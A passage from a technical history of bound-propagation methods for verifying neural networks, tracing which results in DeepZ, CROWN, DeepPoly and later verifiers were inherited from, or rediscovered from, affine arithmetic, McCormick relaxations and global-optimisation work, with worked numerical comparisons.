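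For x⁴ on [0, 1] with x₀ = 0 and k = 2, the second derivative is 12x², so the classical method gives the bounds 0 and 6x². AutoBound gives 0 and x², the tightest bounds of this form. For xᵏ⁺ᵐ, Streeter and Dillon prove that the classical interval is wider by a factor of C(k + m, m), which is 252 for k = m = 5.

Any sound remainder must cover the true error of the Taylor polynomial, which is already 9.4 million for the Runge function at degree ten. A tighter remainder therefore does not remove the limit that Xie and Alanwar found.

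## Which later results were inherited, rediscovered or new

Several constructions in neural network verifiers match older ones. DeepZ's ReLU rule is a Chebyshev approximation, and Fast-Lin computes the same bounds as a zonotope. A match alone does not show where a construction came from, so one also has to compare publication dates and check which earlier work each paper acknowledges.

### Three verdicts

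A result is inherited if the later paper credits an earlier one for it. It is rediscovered if the same construction appeared earlier but the later paper does not credit it. It is new if a search finds no earlier equivalent. "New" is the least secure of the three labels, because a single overlooked paper can overturn it.

"Rediscovered" describes the published record, not what the researchers knew. They may have known of an earlier method but not cited it directly, because they considered it common knowledge or credited it through an intermediate source. DeepZ, for example, cites Taylor1+, which cites Comba and Stolfi.

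Matches also differ in strength. Wong and Kolter's layer bounds and Fast-Lin's match exactly, since they are the same formula for the same function. Applying a general recipe to a new function is a weak case of rediscovery. For example, the 1993 recipe covers any function of one variable, and for a convex function such as ReLU, it leads to DeepZ's formula in a few lines. Someone still had to notice that the recipe fits neural networks and show that it works on large ones.

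Each verdict applies to a pair of results, so one paper can inherit from one predecessor and rediscover another.

Xie and Alanwar say unusually clearly what they inherited. They call the linear enclosures of affine arithmetic a "linear precedent" for their Chebyshev polynomials. They also acknowledge earlier uses of Chebyshev polynomials with error bounds in computer-assisted proofs and global optimisation, and claim as new only the combination with polynomial zonotopes for reachability. Sound linear relaxations already existed for softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, so they claim only the first polynomial treatment.

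### What the network verifiers cite

A paper on a verifier could cite five bodies of earlier work: Comba and Stolfi on affine arithmetic, Hansen on generalized intervals, Ghorbal and colleagues on Taylor1+, Berz and Makino on Taylor models, and McCormick's 1976 relaxations for global optimisation. The DeepZ paper has 30 references and cites only Taylor1+ from this list.

In the DeepZ paper, Singh and colleagues write that the zonotope abstraction builds on affine arithmetic, and they chose the abstraction because it is fast and exact for affine transformations. A bibliography on Stolfi's website lists their paper and quotes their sentence about affine arithmetic. DeepZ therefore inherited the practice of carrying affine forms through a network's layers.

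Singh and colleagues call the activation rules the novel contribution of their work. The ReLU rule is a weak case of rediscovery. The sigmoid rule extends the min-range approximation to S-shaped functions. This extension may have had a precursor too, since INTLAB's affine package has a min-range mode and covers the arctangent, another S-shaped function.

DeepZ's relation to the other verifiers of the time is easier to trace because its paper cites both Wong and Kolter's paper and Fast-Lin. Singh and colleagues write that DeepZ, unlike those two methods, needs no backward pass.

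The link to affine arithmetic is more explicit in later papers. Szász and colleagues describe DeepZ and RefineZono as using affine arithmetic, for which they cite de Figueiredo and Stolfi's 2004 survey.

The reference lists of AI2, ReluVal, Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepPoly and Wong and Kolter's paper still need the same check against the five names. Until then, we can't tell whether these verifiers' results were inherited or rediscovered. We can still rule out "new" for any result with an earlier equivalent, whatever the paper cites.

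Some of these papers state clearly what they present as their own contribution. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* lists symbolic interval arithmetic among ReluVal's novel techniques. Zhang and colleagues present CROWN as a general framework that includes Fast-Lin as a special case and can also use quadratic bounds on activation functions. In *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) claim that DeepPoly was the first to prove robustness to image rotations, including the pixel interpolation they require. It did so by splitting the problem into parts. This claim to a new application can be correct even if the underlying construction is old.

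### McCormick's convex and concave bounds

Global optimisation means finding the lowest value of a function over a region and proving that no lower value exists. The proof needs sound lower bounds, so researchers in this field faced the problem of computing them decades before verification researchers did.

McCormick's method applies to any function built from sums, products and functions of one variable. For every intermediate quantity, it carries an interval and two functions of the inputs that bound the quantity, a convex one from below and a concave one from above. To add two quantities, it adds their lower functions and adds their upper functions. If a ReLU's input lies in [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the new lower function is the ReLU of the input's lower function. The new upper function is the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u), evaluated at the input's upper function.

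For a single ReLU, these two functions are the edges of the triangle that Planet used in 2017. The triangle is therefore another application of a general method to a new function.

The two-layer network from the discussion of back-substitution shows how McCormick's method differs from CROWN. Its inputs lie in [−1, 1], and its output is

v = ReLU(a₁ + a₂) − ReLU(a₁ − a₂),

where a₁ = ReLU(s), a₂ = ReLU(t), s = x₁ + x₂ and t = x₁ − x₂. The true range of v is [0, 2]. McCormick's rules place a₁ between ReLU(s) and 0.5s + 1, and a₂ between ReLU(t) and 0.5t + 1. The first ReLU in v is stable. The second has an input in [−2, 2], so its upper function is

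0.5(0.5s + 1 − ReLU(t)) + 1 = 0.25s − 0.5 ReLU(t) + 1.5.

Subtracting this from the lower function of a₁ + a₂ gives

v ≥ ReLU(s) − 0.25s + 1.5 ReLU(t) − 1.5.

Since ReLU(s) − 0.25s is never negative, McCormick's method gives a lower bound of −1.5 on v. Back-substitution gives a tighter bound of −1. McCormick's method bounds the two ReLUs in v separately before subtracting them, so it uses the lower function of a₁ in the first ReLU and the upper function of a₁ in the second. Back-substitution first adds the two coefficients of a₁, which gives 0.5, and then uses only the lower line of a₁.

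### Linear bounds carried forward

In *McCormick-Based Relaxations of Algorithms* (2009), Alexander Mitsos, Benoît Chachuat and Paul Barton extended McCormick's relaxation method to computer programs with a fixed number of steps, a class that includes feed-forward networks. Their test problems included fitting the parameters of differential equations, where the function to be minimised contained a numerical solver.

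They also turned the curved bounds into linear ones. A convex function never falls below its tangents, so any tangent to the lower function is also a lower bound. At a kink, any slope between those on the two sides also works, and is called a subgradient. The program computes subgradients alongside the bounds, one operation at a time, starting from the inputs.

Take the bound on v at the centre of the input box, where s = t = 0, and use slope 0 for both ReLU(s) and ReLU(t). The result is

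v ≥ −0.25s − 1.5,

which is at least −2. This is the bound that forward propagation of the two lines around each ReLU gave earlier. Slope 0.25 for ReLU(s) would have kept −1.5. The choice of subgradient at the kink is thus the same freedom that α-CROWN later used when it made the slopes of the lower lines adjustable.

ReluVal also carries a lower and an upper linear function forward through a network. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* identifies both with star sets, which are affine images of a set of parameters. Here the parameters are the network's inputs, so ReluVal, much like Hansen's method, has no symbols for errors introduced during propagation. At an unstable ReLU it usually uses a constant, which is cruder than a tangent. The general idea of its symbolic intervals was available in 2009, so that idea was not new.

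Optimisation researchers also applied these methods to neural networks. In *Deterministic Global Optimization with Artificial Neural Networks Embedded* (2019), Artur Schweidtmann and Mitsos passed McCormick relaxations through networks with tanh units. They wanted to optimise over a trained network, such as one that models a chemical process, rather than to prove robustness.

### Linear bounds carried backward

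The closest precursor of CROWN is *Interval Analysis on Directed Acyclic Graphs for Global Optimization* (2005) by Hermann Schichl and Arnold Neumaier. They represent a formula as a graph with one node for each variable and operation. A forward pass computes an interval for every node. They then describe two ways to compute linear bounds with a backward pass from the result to the inputs.

One way uses interval slopes. A row of intervals S is an interval slope of f if f(x) lies in f(c) + S(x − c) for every x in the box, where the point c is held fixed. The backward pass accumulates S the way backpropagation accumulates derivatives. Schichl and Neumaier credit the backward evaluation of slopes to Christian Bliek's 1992 thesis.

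For y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with c = 0, each ReLU has the slope [0, 1], and the pass gives

y in [0, 2]x₁ + [−1, 1]x₂.

This method gives the range [−3, 3], while the true range is [0, 2] and plain intervals give [0, 4]. The two contributions of x₂ do not cancel, because each coefficient is an interval. The method resembles Hansen's more than CROWN's.

Schichl and Neumaier call the other way recursive backward underestimation. In outline, it is the back-substitution of CROWN and DeepPoly, applied to the nodes of a graph instead of the neurons of a network. The intervals from the forward pass determine the linear bounds for each node.

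The table compares the methods on both small networks, with 0 as the lower line or subgradient for every unstable ReLU.

| Method | What it carries | Direction | Range of y | Range of v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True range | – | – | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| McCormick, 1976 | convex and concave functions | forward | [0, 3] | [−1.5, 3] |
| Mitsos and colleagues, 2009 | two linear functions | forward | [0, 3] | [−2, 3] |
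| Schichl and Neumaier, 2005, slopes | interval slopes | backward | [−3, 3] | [−5, 5] |
| Schichl and Neumaier, 2005, underestimation | one linear function per bound | backward | [0, 3] | [−1, 3] |
| CROWN or DeepPoly, 2018–19 | one linear function per bound | backward | [0, 3] | [−1, 3] |

The last two rows agree because the interval ranges from the forward pass already show which ReLUs are stable in these examples. The methods would give different results in a deeper network, because Schichl and Neumaier take the ranges of intermediate nodes from interval evaluation and the constraints of the optimisation problem, while CROWN bounds every hidden neuron with its own backward pass. CROWN's intermediate ranges are usually tighter but take more computation. CROWN also processes whole layers as matrices and has a rule for choosing the lower slope.

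*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2020) takes the ranges of hidden neurons from interval bound propagation and uses one backward pass to bound the output. This is a return to the 2005 arrangement, applied to a network and without the ranges that optimisers get from constraints.

Back-substitution with different upper and lower lines therefore predates CROWN and DeepPoly. As with DeepZ, the earlier work describes a general procedure and the later work uses a new function, but the match is closer here because the whole algorithm is the same, not only the rule for one operation.

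### Affine arithmetic enters the field again in 2024

*Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, version of October 2024) is the clearest recent case of rediscovery. It applies affine arithmetic to neural networks to reduce the wrapping effect, six years after AI2 and DeepZ had used it there.

The paper credits earlier work in numerical analysis, citing de Figueiredo and Stolfi for affine arithmetic, Lohner for rotating coordinates, Neumaier for the wrapping effect, and Berz and Makino for Taylor models. It calls affine arithmetic a special case of Taylor models, which is true only if every remainder becomes a new variable. It does not cite AI2, Taylor1+, Fast-Lin or the original CROWN paper, and it cites the DeepZ paper only as an example of methods for training robust networks.

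### Interval growth in orthogonal layers

Krukowski and colleagues analyse a network of k linear layers with random orthogonal matrices, so each layer rotates or reflects its input without changing lengths. The input ranges over the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ.

In one layer, the half-width of each output's interval is the sum of the absolute values in a row of the matrix. Such a row is a random vector of length 1, and for large n the average of this sum is about

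√(2n/π).

The actual value is rarely far from the average. The paper gives the variance as about 1 + 1/π, but the correct limit is 1 − 3/π, or about 0.045, so the values are even more concentrated than the proof requires.

Interval bound propagation multiplies the half-width by about √(2n/π) at every layer, giving about (2n/π)^(k/2) after k layers. The product of all k matrices is also a random orthogonal matrix, so the smallest box around the true output has a half-width of about √(2n/π), whatever k is. The interval result is therefore too wide by a factor of about (2n/π)^((k−1)/2). For five layers, this factor is about 4,000 when n = 100 and about 400,000 when n = 1,000.

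Moore's rotating square is the case n = 2. A turn of 45 degrees widens the box by a factor of √2, and the average factor over all angles is 4/π, or about 1.27. The formal statement of the theorem omits the word "random", but the theorem is false without it, because layers that copy their input are orthogonal and cause no growth. The theorem also covers only linear networks. ReLU layers change the growth rate, and training changes the weights.

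Earlier work on neural networks had already addressed the wrapping effect and its remedy, though perhaps not under that name. Krukowski and colleagues nevertheless describe the effect as previously unexplored in these networks. Singh and colleagues chose affine forms in 2018 because these pass through affine layers without loss, which prevents wrapping. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2024), Mao, Müller and others showed that interval bounds on deep linear networks loosen with width and depth while the weights are still random. Krukowski and colleagues cite this paper and reach the same conclusion, though their explicit factor for orthogonal layers may be new.

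### A ReLU rule with a smaller slope

For a ReLU whose input z has the range [l, u] with l < 0 < u, Krukowski and colleagues start with a line that is 0 at l and τu at u, where τ is a number from 0 to 1. Its slope is

c = τu/(u − l).

The rest follows the usual recipe of affine arithmetic: they centre the line and cover the remaining error with a new noise symbol.

Setting τ = 1 gives DeepZ's rule. Other values of τ give the wider parallelograms that Singh and colleagues had also considered, with lower edge cz and upper edge cz + (1 − c)u. Krukowski and colleagues choose τ = λ = u/(u − l), which makes the slope λ² instead of DeepZ's λ. They report that this value gave reasonably small overestimation in experiments and is fast to compute.

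The error term is then 1 + λ times as large as DeepZ's, but the smallest possible output rises from λl to λ²l, closer to the true minimum of 0. The largest possible output is u in both cases.

| | DeepZ (τ = 1) | Krukowski and colleagues (τ = λ) |
|---|---|---|
| Slope on [−1, 1] | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Error term on [−1, 1] | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Output range on [−1, 1] | [−0.5, 1] | [−0.25, 1] |
| Range of y (true range [0, 2]) | [−1, 3] | [−0.5, 3.5] |
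| Range of v (true range [0, 2]) | [−2.25, 3.5] | [−2.01, 3.625] |
| Range of ReLU(z) − 0.5z for z in [−2, 2] (true range [0, 1]) | [0, 1] | [−0.5, 2] |

The new rule moves part of the way from the Chebyshev approximation towards the min-range approximation, which has slope 0 for ReLU. On v, the smaller slope gives a slightly narrower range but a looser upper bound. In the last row, where DeepZ is exact, the smaller slope gives a range 2.5 times as wide. The paper contains no comparison with τ = 1, so it is unclear whether the change helps on real networks.

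### Doubletons and softmax

The paper also adapts doubletons, a construction from Lohner's line of work. A doubleton is a set of the form

x + Cr + Qq,

where x is a point, C and Q are matrices, and r and q range over boxes. The part Cr describes the linear dependence on the inputs, and Qq collects the errors in a coordinate system that usually rotates with the set. An affine layer multiplies both matrices exactly.

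After an activation function, the program must fit the new errors into Qq. It chooses a new orthogonal coordinate system and encloses the old and new errors together in a box there. This limits the number of columns, whereas affine arithmetic adds noise symbols, but the matrix computations take on the order of n³ operations when the largest layer has n neurons. The dimension stays fixed in differential equations but layers differ in size, so Krukowski and colleagues had to adapt the method. If no one had applied doubletons to networks before, this application is the stronger candidate for "new" in the paper, although Krukowski and colleagues recommend affine arithmetic because it is much faster.

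One method for softmax uses a first-order Taylor expansion at the centre and bounds the second derivatives. The i-th probability is the exponential of the i-th score divided by the sum of all the exponentials. The method divides the numerator and denominator by the i-th exponential, which leaves only differences between scores. With two equal scores t in [−1, 1], the usual formula e^t/(e^t + e^t) gives [0.07, 3.7] in interval arithmetic, whereas the rewritten one, 1/(1 + e⁰), gives exactly 0.5. A robustness proof can omit softmax, since softmax does not change which score is highest.

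### Experiments without a zonotope verifier

Krukowski and colleagues compared affine arithmetic, doubletons and interval bound propagation. They tested convolutional networks of three sizes on images of digits, house numbers and objects, and a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons on a small set of 8 × 8 digit images. As a reference, they evaluated each network at 1,000 random points in the input box and took the smallest box containing the outputs.

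The true output range must contain the sampled range and lie within the affine one, so if the sampled and affine ranges are close, both are close to the true range. They were close on the medium and large digit networks, where affine arithmetic did far better than intervals. Even for fairly small perturbations, interval bounds often reached a width of 1, which allows every probability from 0 to 1. Doubletons gave almost the same widths as affine arithmetic but were too slow for the larger networks. Training with interval bounds reduced the differences, more so for larger training perturbations, in line with the results of Gowal and colleagues.

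The main tests used inputs near a decision boundary, many of them mixtures of two images. A small change there can alter the label, so these tests measure how tight the bounds are, not how many images a verifier can prove robust.

The comparison confirms that affine forms give tighter bounds than intervals, which Singh and colleagues already assumed when they chose their domain. It includes no zonotope verifier such as DeepZ and no linear relaxation such as CROWN, so it gives no evidence of progress over verifiers from 2018.

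Krukowski and colleagues also claim that, to their knowledge, they are the first to handle rounding errors and obtain guaranteed bounds. But Singh and colleagues had already claimed soundness under floating-point arithmetic in the abstract of the DeepZ paper, and Szász and colleagues list both DeepZ and DeepPoly among the verifiers for which this claim is made. Krukowski and colleagues do use a different implementation, the C++ library CAPD, which comes from rigorous computation with differential equations.

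The paper's method is inherited from affine arithmetic, but it is a rediscovery of what zonotope verifiers already used. The paper cites DeepZ, so its authors knew of that work, but the only use they make of it suggests they did not recognise that DeepZ uses the same method. A comparison with DeepZ in a later version would settle whether the smaller slope is an improvement.

### Slopes optimised by gradient

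Neither Comba and Stolfi nor McCormick proposed adjusting slopes to improve the final bound, so α-CROWN's gradient-optimised slopes may be new.

Lagrangian duality provides the main objection. The output a of a ReLU satisfies a ≥ z and a ≥ 0. Multiplying the first inequality by α and the second by 1 − α, and adding them, gives

a ≥ αz.

The slope α is therefore a multiplier on a constraint. Raising a bound by adjusting multipliers is a standard technique in optimisation, which Michael Held and Richard Karp used for the travelling salesman problem around 1970. Dvijotham and colleagues applied a dual method to neural networks in 2018, in the verifier that timed out in all of DeepZ's tests.

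The principle behind α-CROWN's computation is not new, but the way it combines two techniques may be. It differentiates through the whole backward pass and adjusts the slopes for intermediate bounds together with those for the output.

### Constraints from splitting

Lagrangian duality also supplies the principle behind β-CROWN's treatment of splits, since optimisers routinely attach multipliers to the conditions that describe a subproblem.

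Program analysis also has an earlier counterpart to β-CROWN's use of split conditions. From 2010, zonotope analyses used the outcome of a test to restrict the noise symbols. For example, an analysis that follows the branch x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 can keep the condition ε₁ + ε₂ ≥ 0, the same condition that a split on the corresponding ReLU provides. Such an analysis needs a linear program, or an approximation to one, to use several conditions fully. β-CROWN includes them in back-substitution with little extra computation and handles many cases in parallel. The evidence supports calling this algorithm new, but not the use of split conditions in a linear enclosure.

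### Computation on graphics processors

GPUPoly runs DeepPoly's analysis on a graphics processor. According to *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network*, which presents the tool, it is as precise as DeepPoly and significantly faster on most networks, though not on those trained on attacked images.

Since the precision is equal, the gain comes from the implementation and not from a tighter enclosure. The idea of using graphics processors is also older, since Knoll and colleagues computed with reduced affine forms on them in 2009. Their forms had three numbers each, however, while a verifier multiplies matrices with thousands of rows, so the size of the problems is new. That size matters in practice because branch and bound depends on how many subproblems a tool can bound in the available time.

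### Bounds as a training objective

Older applications enclosed the behaviour of a fixed system, such as a surface, a filter or a planetary orbit. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter's *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) uses the enclosure to train the system, a neural network. It encloses all the final-layer activations that permitted perturbations of an input can produce, and training adjusts the weights until the worst point in the enclosure receives the right label. After training, the same enclosure can be used to flag suspicious inputs. This check misses no adversarial example within the permitted perturbation, but it may also flag harmless inputs.

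Older research weakens the claim that training with interval bound propagation is new. In 1991, Hisao Ishibuchi and Hideo Tanaka extended backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, to interval inputs. Their network used interval arithmetic to compute an output interval, and training adjusted the weights to improve that output. They wanted to learn from imprecise data and expert knowledge, not to defend against deliberate perturbations, but the computation is close to that of training with interval bound propagation.

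No equally early example of training with linear relaxations is known, so Wong and Kolter's version is the better candidate for "new". However, Krukowski and colleagues, citing work from 2021 and 2024, note that training with plain intervals has given the best results in practice, although intervals are the least accurate of these bounds.
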